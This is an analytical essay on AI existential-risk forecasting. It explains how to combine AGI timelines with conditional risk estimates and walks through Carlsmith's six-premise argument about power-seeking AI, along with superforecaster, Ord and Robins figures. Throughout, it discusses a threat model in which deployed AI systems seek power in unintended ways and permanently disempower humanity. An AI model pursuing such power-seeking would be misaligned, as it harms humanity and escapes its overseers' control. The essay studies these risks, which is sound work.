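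Forecasters with much shorter timelines would need to change the old 15% as well. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance by 2043 and 90% by 2070, their risk estimate given AGI by 2070 depends mostly on the risk if AGI arrives by 2043. In the earlier example, the risk was 25% for arrival by 2043 and 6% for arrival between then and 2070. Multiplying the old 15% by 90% gives 13.5%, but the correct figure is 0.80 × 25% + 0.10 × 6% = 20.6%.

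The probability also changes as time passes, even if the forecaster's views don't. About a tenth of Beckstead's pre-2070 probability was for AGI arriving between September 2022 and October 2026. No AI system has met his definition of AGI, so those dates drop out of the average. If the risk for those dates was 25%, as in the example, his estimate of the risk given AGI by 2070 would fall from about 15% to 14%.

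## What happens when arrival by 2070 is one premise in a chain?

Some forecasters break the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Joe Carlsmith's 5% estimate for a catastrophe by 2070 is one example, and one of its factors is the chance that advanced AI arrives by then. A forecaster whose timelines change may need to update the other factors as well, because they can also depend on the arrival date.

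Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked about what he called APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that give significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

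| Premise | What must happen by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
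| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He based the 65% for timelines on his own view of AI progress and on research at Open Philanthropy, including Cotra's. He gave incentives 80% because planning seems useful for many tasks, though collections of specialized systems might do the same work. He gave alignment difficulty 40% because he was unsure how hard it is to prevent power-seeking in the situations a system actually meets, since testing should reveal many problems before deployment. He expected competition to push careless developers into risky deployments, but thought that $1 trillion of damage, about six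 times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, fell far short of disempowering humanity.

The timelines premise is close to F(2070), but it requires only that someone could affordably build APS systems by then, not that anyone does. The 2070 date also applies to the other premises, so the 5% is the probability of a catastrophe by 2070.

Dividing 5.1% by 65% gives about 8%, the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. The Open Philanthropy contest question set no deadline for the catastrophe, so this figure doesn't answer it. Carlsmith noted that his numbers would be higher if he used a later date or assumed that sufficiently advanced systems exist.

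### How far can the timelines premise move the result?

If the other five probabilities stay the same, adding 10 percentage points to the timelines premise raises the risk by about 0.8 points. Even at 100%, the risk is only 7.9%. Carlsmith thought a probability below 10% for timelines would be "weirdly confident", and 10% gives a risk of 0.8%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the risk ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, so most of the upper part of that range must come from premises other than timelines.

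In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Shorter timelines alone could not have raised it that far, because the product of the other five premises was only 7.9%. With timelines still at 65%, that product would have to rise to more than 15.4%. If only the disempowerment premise changed, it would have to go from 40% to about 78%. He considered raising that premise, because a world with $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI may be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had assumed.

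Scenarios outside the six premises could account for some of the increase. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith had already suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases, which gives 6% or 7%. If these cases also required APS systems to be feasible, certainty about timelines would raise the total to between 9.4% and 11%. He would therefore have needed to become almost certain about timelines to pass 10% without changing any other estimate.

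Other people's answers to the same questions also show how much the overall probability of catastrophe depends on the later premises. Lifland, who reviewed the report, gave arrival by 2070 the same 65% probability as Carlsmith but reached an overall probability of 30%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave arrival by 2070 a 75% probability but reached 0.00002% overall.

### Should an earlier arrival change the other premises?

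Carlsmith's reasons suggest several of the later probabilities depend on the arrival date. On alignment difficulty, he mentioned that 50 years is a long time to make progress. He expected "a good number of warning shots" before any really high-impact failure, and he thought society had a better chance of recovering if capabilities improved slowly. His numbers for these premises are therefore averages over the arrival dates he considered likely. Someone who expects APS systems in 2032 cannot assume those averages apply.

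Suppose the probability that alignment is difficult, high-impact failures occur and disempowerment follows is 16% if APS systems become feasible before 2045, and 5.6% if they become feasible between 2045 and 2070. Suppose also that the chances of feasibility in the two periods are 30% and 35%. The incentives and catastrophe premises multiply to 0.76, so the risk is

0.76 × (0.30 × 16% + 0.35 × 5.6%) = 5.1%

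which matches Carlsmith's result. If new evidence changes the chances for the two periods to 70% and 20%, the risk becomes

0.76 × (0.70 × 16% + 0.20 × 5.6%) = 9.4%

A forecaster who only raised the timelines premise from 65% to 90% would get 7.1%, and so miss more than half of the increase.

The 2070 deadline is another reason to change the later premises, because systems that arrive earlier have more time to cause a catastrophe by then, even if they are no more dangerous. With the average lag of 10 years used earlier, 75% of catastrophes happen by 2070 if arrival is equally likely at any time from 2030 to 2070, and 97% do if every arrival is in the 2030s. If Carlsmith's 7.9% assumed an even spread of arrival dates over 2030 to 2070, moving them all to the 2030s would raise it to about 10%.

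How much the alignment premise should change is less clear. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a reply in which Carlsmith wrote that the ease of alignment seems largely uncorrelated with timelines. That may be true of the problem itself, but the premise also depends on how much of the problem researchers have solved when APS systems become feasible. Carlsmith expected them to have years of work with systems close enough to APS to provide relevant evidence. If they get those years no matter when APS systems arrive, an early arrival should change the premise's probability less.

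Soares thought time mattered much more. He attributed most of humanity's chance of survival to the possibility of having more time than he expected, and would have given much better odds if AGI came after 2070. The reason for a change in timelines matters too. If the probability of the timelines premise rises because AI agents turn out to be easy to build and very useful, the same evidence should raise the probability of the incentives premise.

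### Good Judgment's forecasts

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and estimate the same probabilities. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them AI experts, answered separately. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they and other superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their forecasts. After a final round of updates in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest answers.

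| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six numbers | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

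The superforecasters' overall risk estimate was lower than Carlsmith's even though they thought APS systems by 2070 more likely than he did, so timelines cannot explain the difference. Replacing his probability of arrival with their 80% would raise his overall estimate to 6.3%. They were far more optimistic about what happens after deployment, and many doubted that the permanent disempowerment of humans would be an existential catastrophe. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, toward their views. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he considered the catastrophe premise largely philosophical.

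First-round answers also show that timelines only weakly determined each forecaster's overall probability. Among four forecasters who gave the timelines premise 90% and stated a single overall probability, that probability ranged from 0.1% to 15%.

Multiplying the May medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that the group gave directly. In September the product was higher than the direct answer, at 0.9% compared with a median of 0.3%. More than half of the September forecasters had multiplied their own six answers to get their overall answer. One very low answer makes a forecaster's product tiny, and different people gave their lowest answers to different premises. The median for each premise could therefore be moderate even though most people's products were very small.

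Some forecasters did not get their overall probability by multiplying their answers for the individual premises. One gave six answers that multiply to about 0.4% but put the overall probability at 15%. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that the premises leave out, or they may not have noticed the inconsistency.

### Why do the project's two estimates differ?

Good Judgment's AGI questions, covered in the previous section, gave a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200, more than twice the 1% from Carlsmith's chain. The May 2023 median forecasts for the arrival of AGI were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

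The horizon could explain all of this gap. The 1% covers only catastrophes by 2070, whereas the 2.4% includes catastrophes up to 130 years later. If the horizon were the only difference, about 42% of the catastrophes in the 2.4% would have to happen by 2070. An exponential lag between arrival and catastrophe, averaging about 35 years, would produce this share, given the group's arrival probabilities and arrivals spread evenly between 2023 and 2043 and between 2043 and 2070. Superforecasters might expect a lag this long, since those in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction given AGI by 2070 three times as high by 2200 as by 2100.

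The definition of catastrophe could explain the gap equally well. In Carlsmith's chain, forecasters had to decide whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and their median answer was 40%. The AGI question had no such step and asked only whether humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed. Some forecasters may have counted any permanent disempowerment as a drastic curtailment. Dividing the 1% by 40% to include every disempowerment gives 2.5%, almost exactly the figure from the AGI questions.

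The difference between the two AI definitions should narrow the gap, or even reverse it. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but AGI only a 40% chance of existing by then. Carlsmith pointed out that these answers are technically compatible but questioned whether the definitions differ enough to justify them. An APS system that falls short of AGI could cause a catastrophe that counts toward the 1% but not toward the 2.4%. On the other hand, the chain leaves out catastrophes in which a premise is false, while the AGI question covers any loss of control.

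Multiplying medians could also produce a gap of this size. The 2.4% is the product of two medians, which may come from different people. In Carlsmith's chain, multiplying medians instead of taking the median overall answer changed the result by a factor of five, so it could easily account for a factor of 2.4 here.

The data cannot show how much each explanation contributes. Carlsmith published individual answers for the six premises and the overall probability, but not for the AGI questions, so readers can't calculate each person's version of the 2.4%. The two sets of questions also differ in the horizon, the type of AI and the wording of the catastrophe. Isolating the effect of one of these differences would require asking the same people two questions that differ only in that respect.

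More recent timelines would affect the two estimates differently. In 2026, answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters implied roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 and 80% before 2100, whereas Good Judgment's group had given 12% by 2043. The newer chance of AGI by 2070 must lie between 40% and 80%, so multiplying it by the old 6% gives between 2.4% and 4.8%. In Carlsmith's chain, the timelines premise was already at 80%, so raising it to 100% would increase the 1% to only 1.25% if the other premises stayed the same. Both calculations are rough, because the institute defines AGI differently and earlier arrival could also change the 6%.

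### Do long chains make estimates too low?

Soares argued that Carlsmith's method tends to produce low estimates however dangerous AI is, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will choose probabilities near 50% for each step. Six steps at 50% give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

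Soares's answers to the six premises multiply to about 69%. He gave the timelines premise 85%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, but this difference explains very little of their disagreement. If they swapped timelines estimates, Carlsmith's chain would give 6.7% and Soares's would still give 53%.

Carlsmith tried to check for this bias by reducing the argument to three premises. He kept timelines at 65% and assigned 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to catastrophic disempowerment. The product is again about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence because he already knew his answer from the longer version and, as he acknowledged, had become used to thinking in six steps.

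The arrival date is relevant to Soares's objection because it can make the later premises true or false together. Suppose APS systems are certain to become feasible by 2070 and are equally likely to do so early or late. If they do so early, the alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment premises each have an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before. If they do so late, each has a 40% chance. The probability that all three are true is

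0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 28.8%

Someone who considers each premise separately would average 80% and 40% to get 60% for each, then multiply the three probabilities to get only 21.6%. The correct probabilities to multiply are 60%, 67% and 72%, because each premise that turns out to be true makes an early arrival more likely, which raises the probability of the next premise.

Carlsmith agreed that forecasters can miss such correlations but did not accept that long chains are always misleading. The claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, for example, requires several unlikely events. He thought a good argument should make any shared cause a separate premise, and he named timelines, society's competence and the speed of takeoff as candidates. He also defended the timelines premise as "fairly minimal", since dangerous AI has to be possible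 before it can cause a catastrophe. Splitting that premise into early and late arrival, with separate probabilities for what follows each, would keep it in the argument and remove this source of bias.

Good Judgment asked its forecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the risk directly. The May medians are consistent with Soares's objection, because the direct estimate of 1% is higher than the 0.2% from multiplying. But the September medians show the opposite, and taking medians could explain both results, so these figures are poor evidence about whether long chains bias individual forecasters.

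Soares also pointed out that a chain can describe survival instead of catastrophe. In his illustration, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Uncertainty about timelines lowers the probability of survival in this chain, rather than the probability of catastrophe as in Carlsmith's.

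Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even with less than 20 years to prepare. If the chance of survival were 20% in that case, and 75% × 60% = 45% with more time, the overall chance of survival would be 0.50 × 45% + 0.50 × 20% = 32.5%. The remaining 67.5% would be the probability of catastrophe, averaged over early and late arrival.

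## When does a stated risk already include the forecaster's timelines?

Carlsmith's 5% probability of a catastrophe by 2070 already includes his 65% chance that advanced AI becomes feasible by then. Multiplying the 5% by 65% to allow for uncertain timelines would count that uncertainty twice. His report lists all six of his probabilities, which makes the mistake easy to avoid, but many forecasters publish only a final figure.

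Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and the chance of AGI by then at 50%. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, the expert's risk given AGI by 2100 is 10% / 0.50 = 20%. A modeler who accepts that 20% but gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 should get 0.80 × 20% = 16%. Multiplying the expert's 10% by 80% instead gives 8%, which is lower than the expert's own estimate even though the modeler thinks AGI is more likely to arrive.

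This is double counting, because it applies timeline beliefs to a risk figure that already includes them. The 8% is the correct 16% multiplied by the expert's 50% chance of arrival, which should have been divided out. The error is therefore largest when the expert doubted that AGI would arrive in time. If the expert had given AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 and the same 20% risk given arrival, the stated risk would be 19%, and multiplying it by 80% would give 15.2%, close to the correct 16%.

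### Replacing the expert's chance of arrival

To use the expert's figure with different timelines, the modeler has to divide out the expert's chance of arrival before multiplying by their own:

corrected risk = stated risk × F(modeler) / F(expert)

F(expert) and F(modeler) are the expert's and the modeler's probabilities that AGI arrives by the horizon of the stated risk. In the example, 10% × 80% / 50% = 16%. The stated risk and F(expert) must come from the same person, but the contest entry divided Metaculus users' 17% by Cotra's 65%.

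The formula also assumes that the risk is the same for every arrival date. Suppose the expert and the modeler both think early arrival is more dangerous:

| AGI arrives | Risk given arrival then | Expert's chance of arrival | Modeler's chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2050 | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| 2050–2100 | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| Overall risk by 2100 | | 10% | 27% |

The expert still has a 50% chance of arrival and a 10% risk, and the modeler an 80% chance of arrival, so the formula still gives 16%. The correct figure is 27%, because most of the modeler's probability is on the dangerous early dates. A second modeler who also gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100, but puts only 10% before 2050 and 70% between 2050 and 2100, would have a risk of 14.5%. No single multiplier can be right for both modelers, so they need the expert's risk for each range of dates, and they must agree with those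 risks.

The expert and the modeler must also mean the same thing by AGI. If the expert's 50% is for superintelligence and the modeler's 80% is for human-level AI, the ratio compares the probabilities of two different events. If the modeler gives superintelligence only a 60% chance by 2100, the result should be 12%.

Finally, the lag between arrival and catastrophe must be short compared with the time left before the horizon. Suppose the expert spreads the 50% evenly over 2060 to 2100, and the lag follows an exponential distribution with an average of 20 years. Only 57% of the resulting catastrophes would happen by 2100, so a stated risk of 10% implies a 35% chance that AGI eventually causes a catastrophe. If the modeler spreads the 80% evenly over 2030 to 2070, about 90% of the catastrophes would happen by 2100, and the risk by then would be about 25% instead of 16%.

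### Raising a risk that already assumes short timelines

Multiplying an overall risk by the chance that AGI arrives counts that chance twice, which makes the result too low. Double counting can also make a result too high if someone raises an expert's estimate of the risk given AGI because they expect AGI soon, since the expert may have already assumed an early arrival.

Suppose an expert thinks that AGI, if it arrives at all, has an 80% chance of arriving before 2035 and a 20% chance of arriving later, and that the risk of catastrophe is 35% in the first case and 10% in the second. The expert's overall risk given AGI is then 0.80 × 35% + 0.20 × 10% = 30%. A modeler with the same timelines who raises this by half because "there is so little time to prepare" gets 45%. This can't be right, because the expert puts the risk at only 35% even if AGI arrives before 2035. If the modeler put the chance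 of early arrival at 90% instead of 80%, the overall risk would rise only to 32.5%.

The same caution applies to risk figures with a near deadline. Hubinger's "more than 10%" for human extinction within a decade already includes his chance that sufficiently dangerous AI arrives in time. Someone who expects such AI by 2030 should raise his figure only if they are more confident than Hubinger that it will arrive early.

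### Subtracting safety work twice

Timelines also determine how many years of safety research happen before AGI arrives. An expert might think AGI would carry a 40% risk if it arrived now, but expect it in 20 years and expect research to halve the risk by then. The expert would therefore give a 20% risk given AGI. A modeler who mistakes the 20% for the risk if AGI arrived now, and halves it again for the 20 years of research, would get 10%.

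The modeler should change the 20% only if they expect more or less research than the expert did. If the modeler expects AGI in 10 years, and research removes a constant proportion of the risk each year, the risk would be 28%.

The risk curves discussed earlier could contain this mistake. If McAleese had started his straight line at Ord's 10% instead of 50%, the line would have reached zero by 2032, even though Ord had already allowed for decades of safety work in his estimate.

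### Treating a conditional risk as an overall risk

The opposite mistake to double counting is leaving out the chance that AGI arrives. Reporting the expert's 20% risk given AGI by 2100 as "a 20% risk by 2100" doubles the expert's actual figure of 10%. Quoting the Future Fund's 15% without its condition would also overstate the risk from AGI by 2070, which is roughly 6% on Beckstead's timelines.

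Leaving out the chance that AGI arrives in time overstates the risk by a factor of 1/F(expert). The error is small for forecasters who are nearly certain of arrival, but it makes the risk five times too high for someone who gives arrival a 20% chance.

### Toby Ord's 10%

Ord has published the two probabilities needed to correct his 10% risk estimate. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview about his book *The Precipice*, he gave about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that, if they do, humanity comes through the transition in charge of its future. His risk given arrival is therefore 20%, and multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival gives 10%.

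Ord based the 50% on his own knowledge of AI and on surveys in which AI experts and the public both gave about the same answer. A passage from his book, quoted in the forum discussion *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI*, also starts from the expert community's view that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming humans in almost every task within the coming century. So the 10% already includes the timelines that AI experts held before 2020. For the 20%, Ord pointed out in the interview that the people working on alignment find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful.

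The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Replacing Ord's 50% with this 80% raises his 10% risk estimate to 16%, while multiplying the 10% by 80% would lower it to 8%.

The 16% is based on the assumption that Ord would give a 20% risk for every arrival date. Suppose instead that his 20% was an average of 30% for arrival before 2050 and 15% for later arrival, and that he put a third of his arrival probability before 2050. The panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and about a 40% chance of arrival between 2050 and 2100, so the risk would be 0.40 × 30% + 0.40 × 15% = 18%.

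Ord's horizon is also slightly unclear. He and his interviewers spoke of both "this century" and "the next 100 years", and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* gives the book's period as the next 100 years, which would end around 2120. The panel's chance of AGI by 2120 must be 80% to 100%, so with a flat risk curve the corrected figure would be 16% to 20%.

Ord's 10% covers more than extinction. He told 80,000 Hours that he was not claiming AI would kill everyone, since even an AI that went badly wrong might keep humans because they are interesting. Humanity would still lose control of its future, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. It is less clear which causes he included. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that "unaligned AI" might or might not cover an obedient system that serves a power-hungry person, or one that makes a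 catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions. A modeler estimating only the risk of AI seizing power therefore can't be sure that Ord's figure is comparable to their own.

#### How much safety work does it assume?

McAleese describes Ord's 10% as conditional on substantial effort to reduce the risk, and thinks the risk would probably be far higher without that effort. But in his book, Ord says only that his estimates incorporate the possibility that humanity takes the risks very seriously, which suggests that the 10% is an average over futures with more and less effort.

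For example, Ord might have thought there was a 75% chance of a serious effort, with an overall risk of 7% if it happened and 19% if it did not. The average would be 0.75 × 7% + 0.25 × 19% = 10%. A reader who was certain that the effort would happen could lower the 10% to 7%. Halving the 10% because safety research is growing would lower it too much, since Ord had already given such growth a high probability.

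#### Comparing it with other figures

McAleese's paper mixes overall and conditional risks. Under the heading "How likely is ASI [artificial superintelligence] to cause an existential catastrophe?", McAleese lists Ord's 10% beside survey results of 18% and 5%. The survey results are conditional on human-level machine intelligence existing, whereas Ord's 10% includes a 50% chance that nothing more intelligent than humanity arrives. Ord's comparable figure, which assumes that something more intelligent does arrive, is 20%, slightly above the first survey's 18%.

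McAleese considered the 10% reasonable on the assumption that superintelligence is very likely this century. If "very likely" means 90%, Ord's risk given arrival would imply an 18% risk this century. McAleese also used the 10% as a lower limit on the risk from a superintelligence created in 2022. Ord's view of the risk given arrival would have put that limit at 20% or more. McAleese's own estimate of 50% would still have been possible, so his main conclusions don't depend on which limit he used.

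People can also mix the two kinds of figure in conversation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin imagined someone 95% confident that AGI would go well if people invent it. Ord replied that someone who put the risk from AI this century at 2% would not be far from his own view. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, Wiblin's 5% risk given AGI is an overall risk of 2.5%, so the two hypothetical people nearly agree even though one figure is more than twice the other.

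#### Have Ord's timelines changed?

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord said that none of his risk estimates had "moved that far". He described the changes in AI risk as mixed, with better governance but more racing between companies. By July 2026, he expected advanced AI much sooner than his 2020 figure suggests. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) gives Ord's median for transformative AI as 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than 100 years away.

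If the interval leaves 10% on each side, Ord's chance of transformative AI within 100 years is between 50% and 90%. If the risk given arrival is still 20%, the overall risk is between 10% and 18%. This range is only a rough guide to what he now believes. He defined transformative AI as AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the rate of scientific progress, which differs slightly from the milestone he used in 2020. He may also have changed his estimate of the risk given arrival, especially if AI arrives in the 2030s, which would leave less time for safety work.

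The whole range also falls well within the uncertainty Ord attached to the original figure. He wrote in the book that each of his estimates could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI means about 3% to 30%.

### Liam Robins's 2.76%

A risk figure can also include the chance that AGI arrives by a given date. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) estimated his "P(doom)", a popular name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, by working through a list of claims that would each give a reason not to expect one. The first was that AGI isn't coming soon, and he took "soon" to mean by 2040. He gave this claim a 15% chance of being true, which left an 85% chance of AGI by 2040.

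Combining his answers gave 30.63%. Robins then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave much lower estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials did not seem alarmed:

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Multiplying the 2.76% by 50% gives 1.4%, but this discounts for timelines twice, because the 2.76% already includes Robins's 85% chance of arrival by then. If every route to catastrophe in his calculation requires AGI by 2040, the correct figure is 2.76% × 50% / 85% = 1.6%. The two results are close because Robins was already fairly confident about arrival. For the same reason, complete certainty about AGI by 2040 would raise his estimate only to 3.2%.

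The three later adjustments matter far more. Together they multiply the risk by 0.09, so no change to his earlier answers could produce a result above 9%, as a commenter named Jason noted. Robins called the adjustments Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), not its probability. A probability of 30.63% corresponds to odds of 0.44. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.04, which is a probability of 3.8%.

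The adjustment for superforecasters also brings in a second set of timelines. It relied on a study in which AI skeptics, most of them superforecasters, put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Their figure could be low because they thought AGI would be safe or because they doubted it would arrive. If Robins wanted to keep his own 85% and use their views only on the danger, he needed their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives. Another commenter, Jeroen Willems, pointed out that the study had deliberately recruited skeptics, so their answers are weak evidence of what superforecasters in general believe.

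Robins described the 2.76% as the chance that AI dooms humanity by 2040, but his calculation requires only that AGI arrives by 2040. He wrote that a long gap between AGI and superintelligence would affect when doom came but not its probability, which is true only if the probability has no cutoff date. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time from 2025 to 2040, and the lag between its arrival and the catastrophe were exponential with an average of 5 years, only 68% of the catastrophes would happen by 2040, and the risk by then would be 1.9%.

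The 2.76% is no longer his estimate. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, called his earlier use of Bayes factors "completely wrong". He recalculated the risk from his own answers as 42.22%, then took a weighted average, with 40% of the weight on this figure and 60% on the superforecasters' latest median of 0.88%:

0.40 × 42.22% + 0.60 × 0.88% = 17.42%

This result averages two figures that include different arrival forecasts. The 42.22% includes Robins's probability of AGI by 2040, while the 0.88% includes the superforecasters' beliefs about AI up to 2050. The superforecasters' question was about AI killing at least 10% of humanity. A reader with different timelines would have to correct each figure separately before averaging them.

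### What should readers ask about a published figure?

The answers to a few questions determine whether a reader can combine a risk figure with their own timelines:

| Question | Ord's 10% | Robins's 2.76% |
|---|---|---|
| Does the figure assume that AGI arrives? | No, it includes a 50% chance of arrival | No, it includes an 85% chance of arrival by 2040 |
| By when must AGI arrive? | 2100 or about 2120 | 2040 |
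| By when must the catastrophe happen? | 2100 or about 2120 | 2040 according to Robins, but his calculation has no deadline |
| Does the risk depend on when AGI arrives within that period? | The split gives one 20% risk for the whole period | The calculation uses the same answers for all dates up to 2040 |
| How much future safety work does it allow for? | Substantial effort | A 20% chance that people can solve the alignment of superintelligence |
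| What counts as a catastrophe? | Permanent loss of humanity's potential, including without extinction | Mainly AI taking over, but also bad futures with aligned AI |
| Does it include anyone else's estimate? | The 50% draws on surveys of experts and the public | The superforecasters' low estimate cuts the risk by 80% |

Anyone who adjusts a forecaster's stated risk for a new reason should ask whether the forecaster already took that reason into account. News that AI is advancing quickly is a reason to raise the estimate only if the forecaster expected slower progress.

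### What if the expert's timelines are unknown?

Many forecasters never publish F(expert), the chance of arrival behind their risk figure. But if only AGI can cause the catastrophe, F(expert) must be at least as high as the stated risk, because the catastrophe can't happen by the horizon unless AGI has arrived by then. An expert who gives a 10% risk by 2100 must therefore put the chance of AGI by 2100 between 10% and 100%.

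If the risk curve is flat and the lag is negligible, these limits put the corrected risk between F(modeler) × the stated risk and F(modeler). For a stated risk of 10%, a modeler who gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100 would get between 8% and 80%. The 8% is the double-counted figure from the opening example, and it is correct only if the expert was certain that AGI would arrive. The 80% is correct if the expert gave AGI a 10% chance and was certain that it would cause a catastrophe.

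Higher stated risks leave a narrower range. Irving's 50% risk has no date, so it implies at least a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI ever arrives. Someone who puts the chance of arrival at 90% and agrees with him about the danger if it arrives would get a risk between 45% and 90%.

The limits can fail if the risk varies with the arrival date. Suppose the expert is certain that AGI will arrive before 2050 and puts the risk at 10%. The modeler thinks there is an 80% chance that it will arrive between 2050 and 2100, and both think the risk would be 5% if it arrived then. The modeler's risk is 4%, below the supposed minimum of 8%. The lower limit on F(expert) can also fail if the stated risk includes catastrophes caused by weaker AI.

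Surveys from the time of the expert's forecast can narrow the range further. If they suggest that the expert's chance of AGI by 2100 was probably between 40% and 90%, a stated risk of 10% implies a risk of 11% to 25% given AGI. The modeler who assigns an 80% chance to AGI arriving by then would get an overall risk between 9% and 20%.

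## How should the numbers be elicited and pooled?

A risk figure is hard to reuse if the expert has not published the timelines behind it. Researchers can avoid this by asking each expert for an arrival distribution and a risk curve, then calculating each expert's overall risk before averaging across experts.

### A procedure in five steps

The survey should begin by defining AGI and the catastrophe and stating when the catastrophe must happen to count. Otherwise, experts will answer different questions. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) surveyed 42 people about the risk from AGI. Some respondents assumed that no other existential catastrophe would happen first, while others allowed for one, and they understood "alignment" differently.

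Published results also need to keep the wording of the question. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post about its panel of AI experts, originally presented 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. An expert could give that answer while being certain that most panelists would say otherwise. The institute reworded the result after criticism.

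The second step is to ask for the probability that AGI arrives in each of several date ranges, with separate options for "after 2100" and "never". The answers must add up to 100%. Without a "never" option, some experts will add their probability that AGI never arrives to the last range, and the calculation will wrongly apply a catastrophe risk to it. Others will answer as if AGI were certain to arrive. Asking only for the year in which AGI will arrive, as Bates did, doesn't show how uncertain the expert is.

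Experts then estimate the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives in each date range. The question should be worded so that they assume AGI arrives in that range for whatever reasons they consider likely, and don't imagine a deliberate delay unless they expect one. Asking about each range separately also prevents readers from applying one average risk to every date.

Calculating the answer to one of these questions from the others saves the forecaster time, but a calculated answer always agrees with the others, so it can't reveal an inconsistency. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters for their overall risk, the chance of some event by 2030, and the risk if the event happened. They then calculated the risk if it didn't happen. For example, an overall risk of 25%, a 20% chance of the event and a 6.1% risk if it happens imply a risk of (25% − 0.20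 × 6.1%) / 0.80 = 29.7% if it doesn't.

The fourth step is to show the expert the overall risk that their answers imply. Suppose an expert first guesses an overall risk of 10% and then gives these answers:

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk given arrival then | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 2035–2050 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 2050–2100 | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
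| After 2100 | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Never | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

The implied risk is twice the guess. The gap can be much larger. One Good Judgment forecaster gave six answers that multiplied to 0.4% but put the overall risk at 15%.

Finally, the expert should be able to revise any of the numbers. The expert in the table might realize that their 10% guess covered only extinction, while the survey's definition also includes permanent loss of control. They might also notice that 30% was their estimate for AGI arriving next year, and that 25% is a better average for the years before 2035. The overall risk would then be 18%. An analyst who scaled every risk down to match the 10% would have missed both reasons for the difference.

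Experts who give their direct guess first may then choose risks that reproduce it, as Lifland may have done with his 50%. If they see the implied total first, they may repeat it as their direct guess. A large survey could use each order with half its experts and compare the answers.

### How well do people answer conditional questions?

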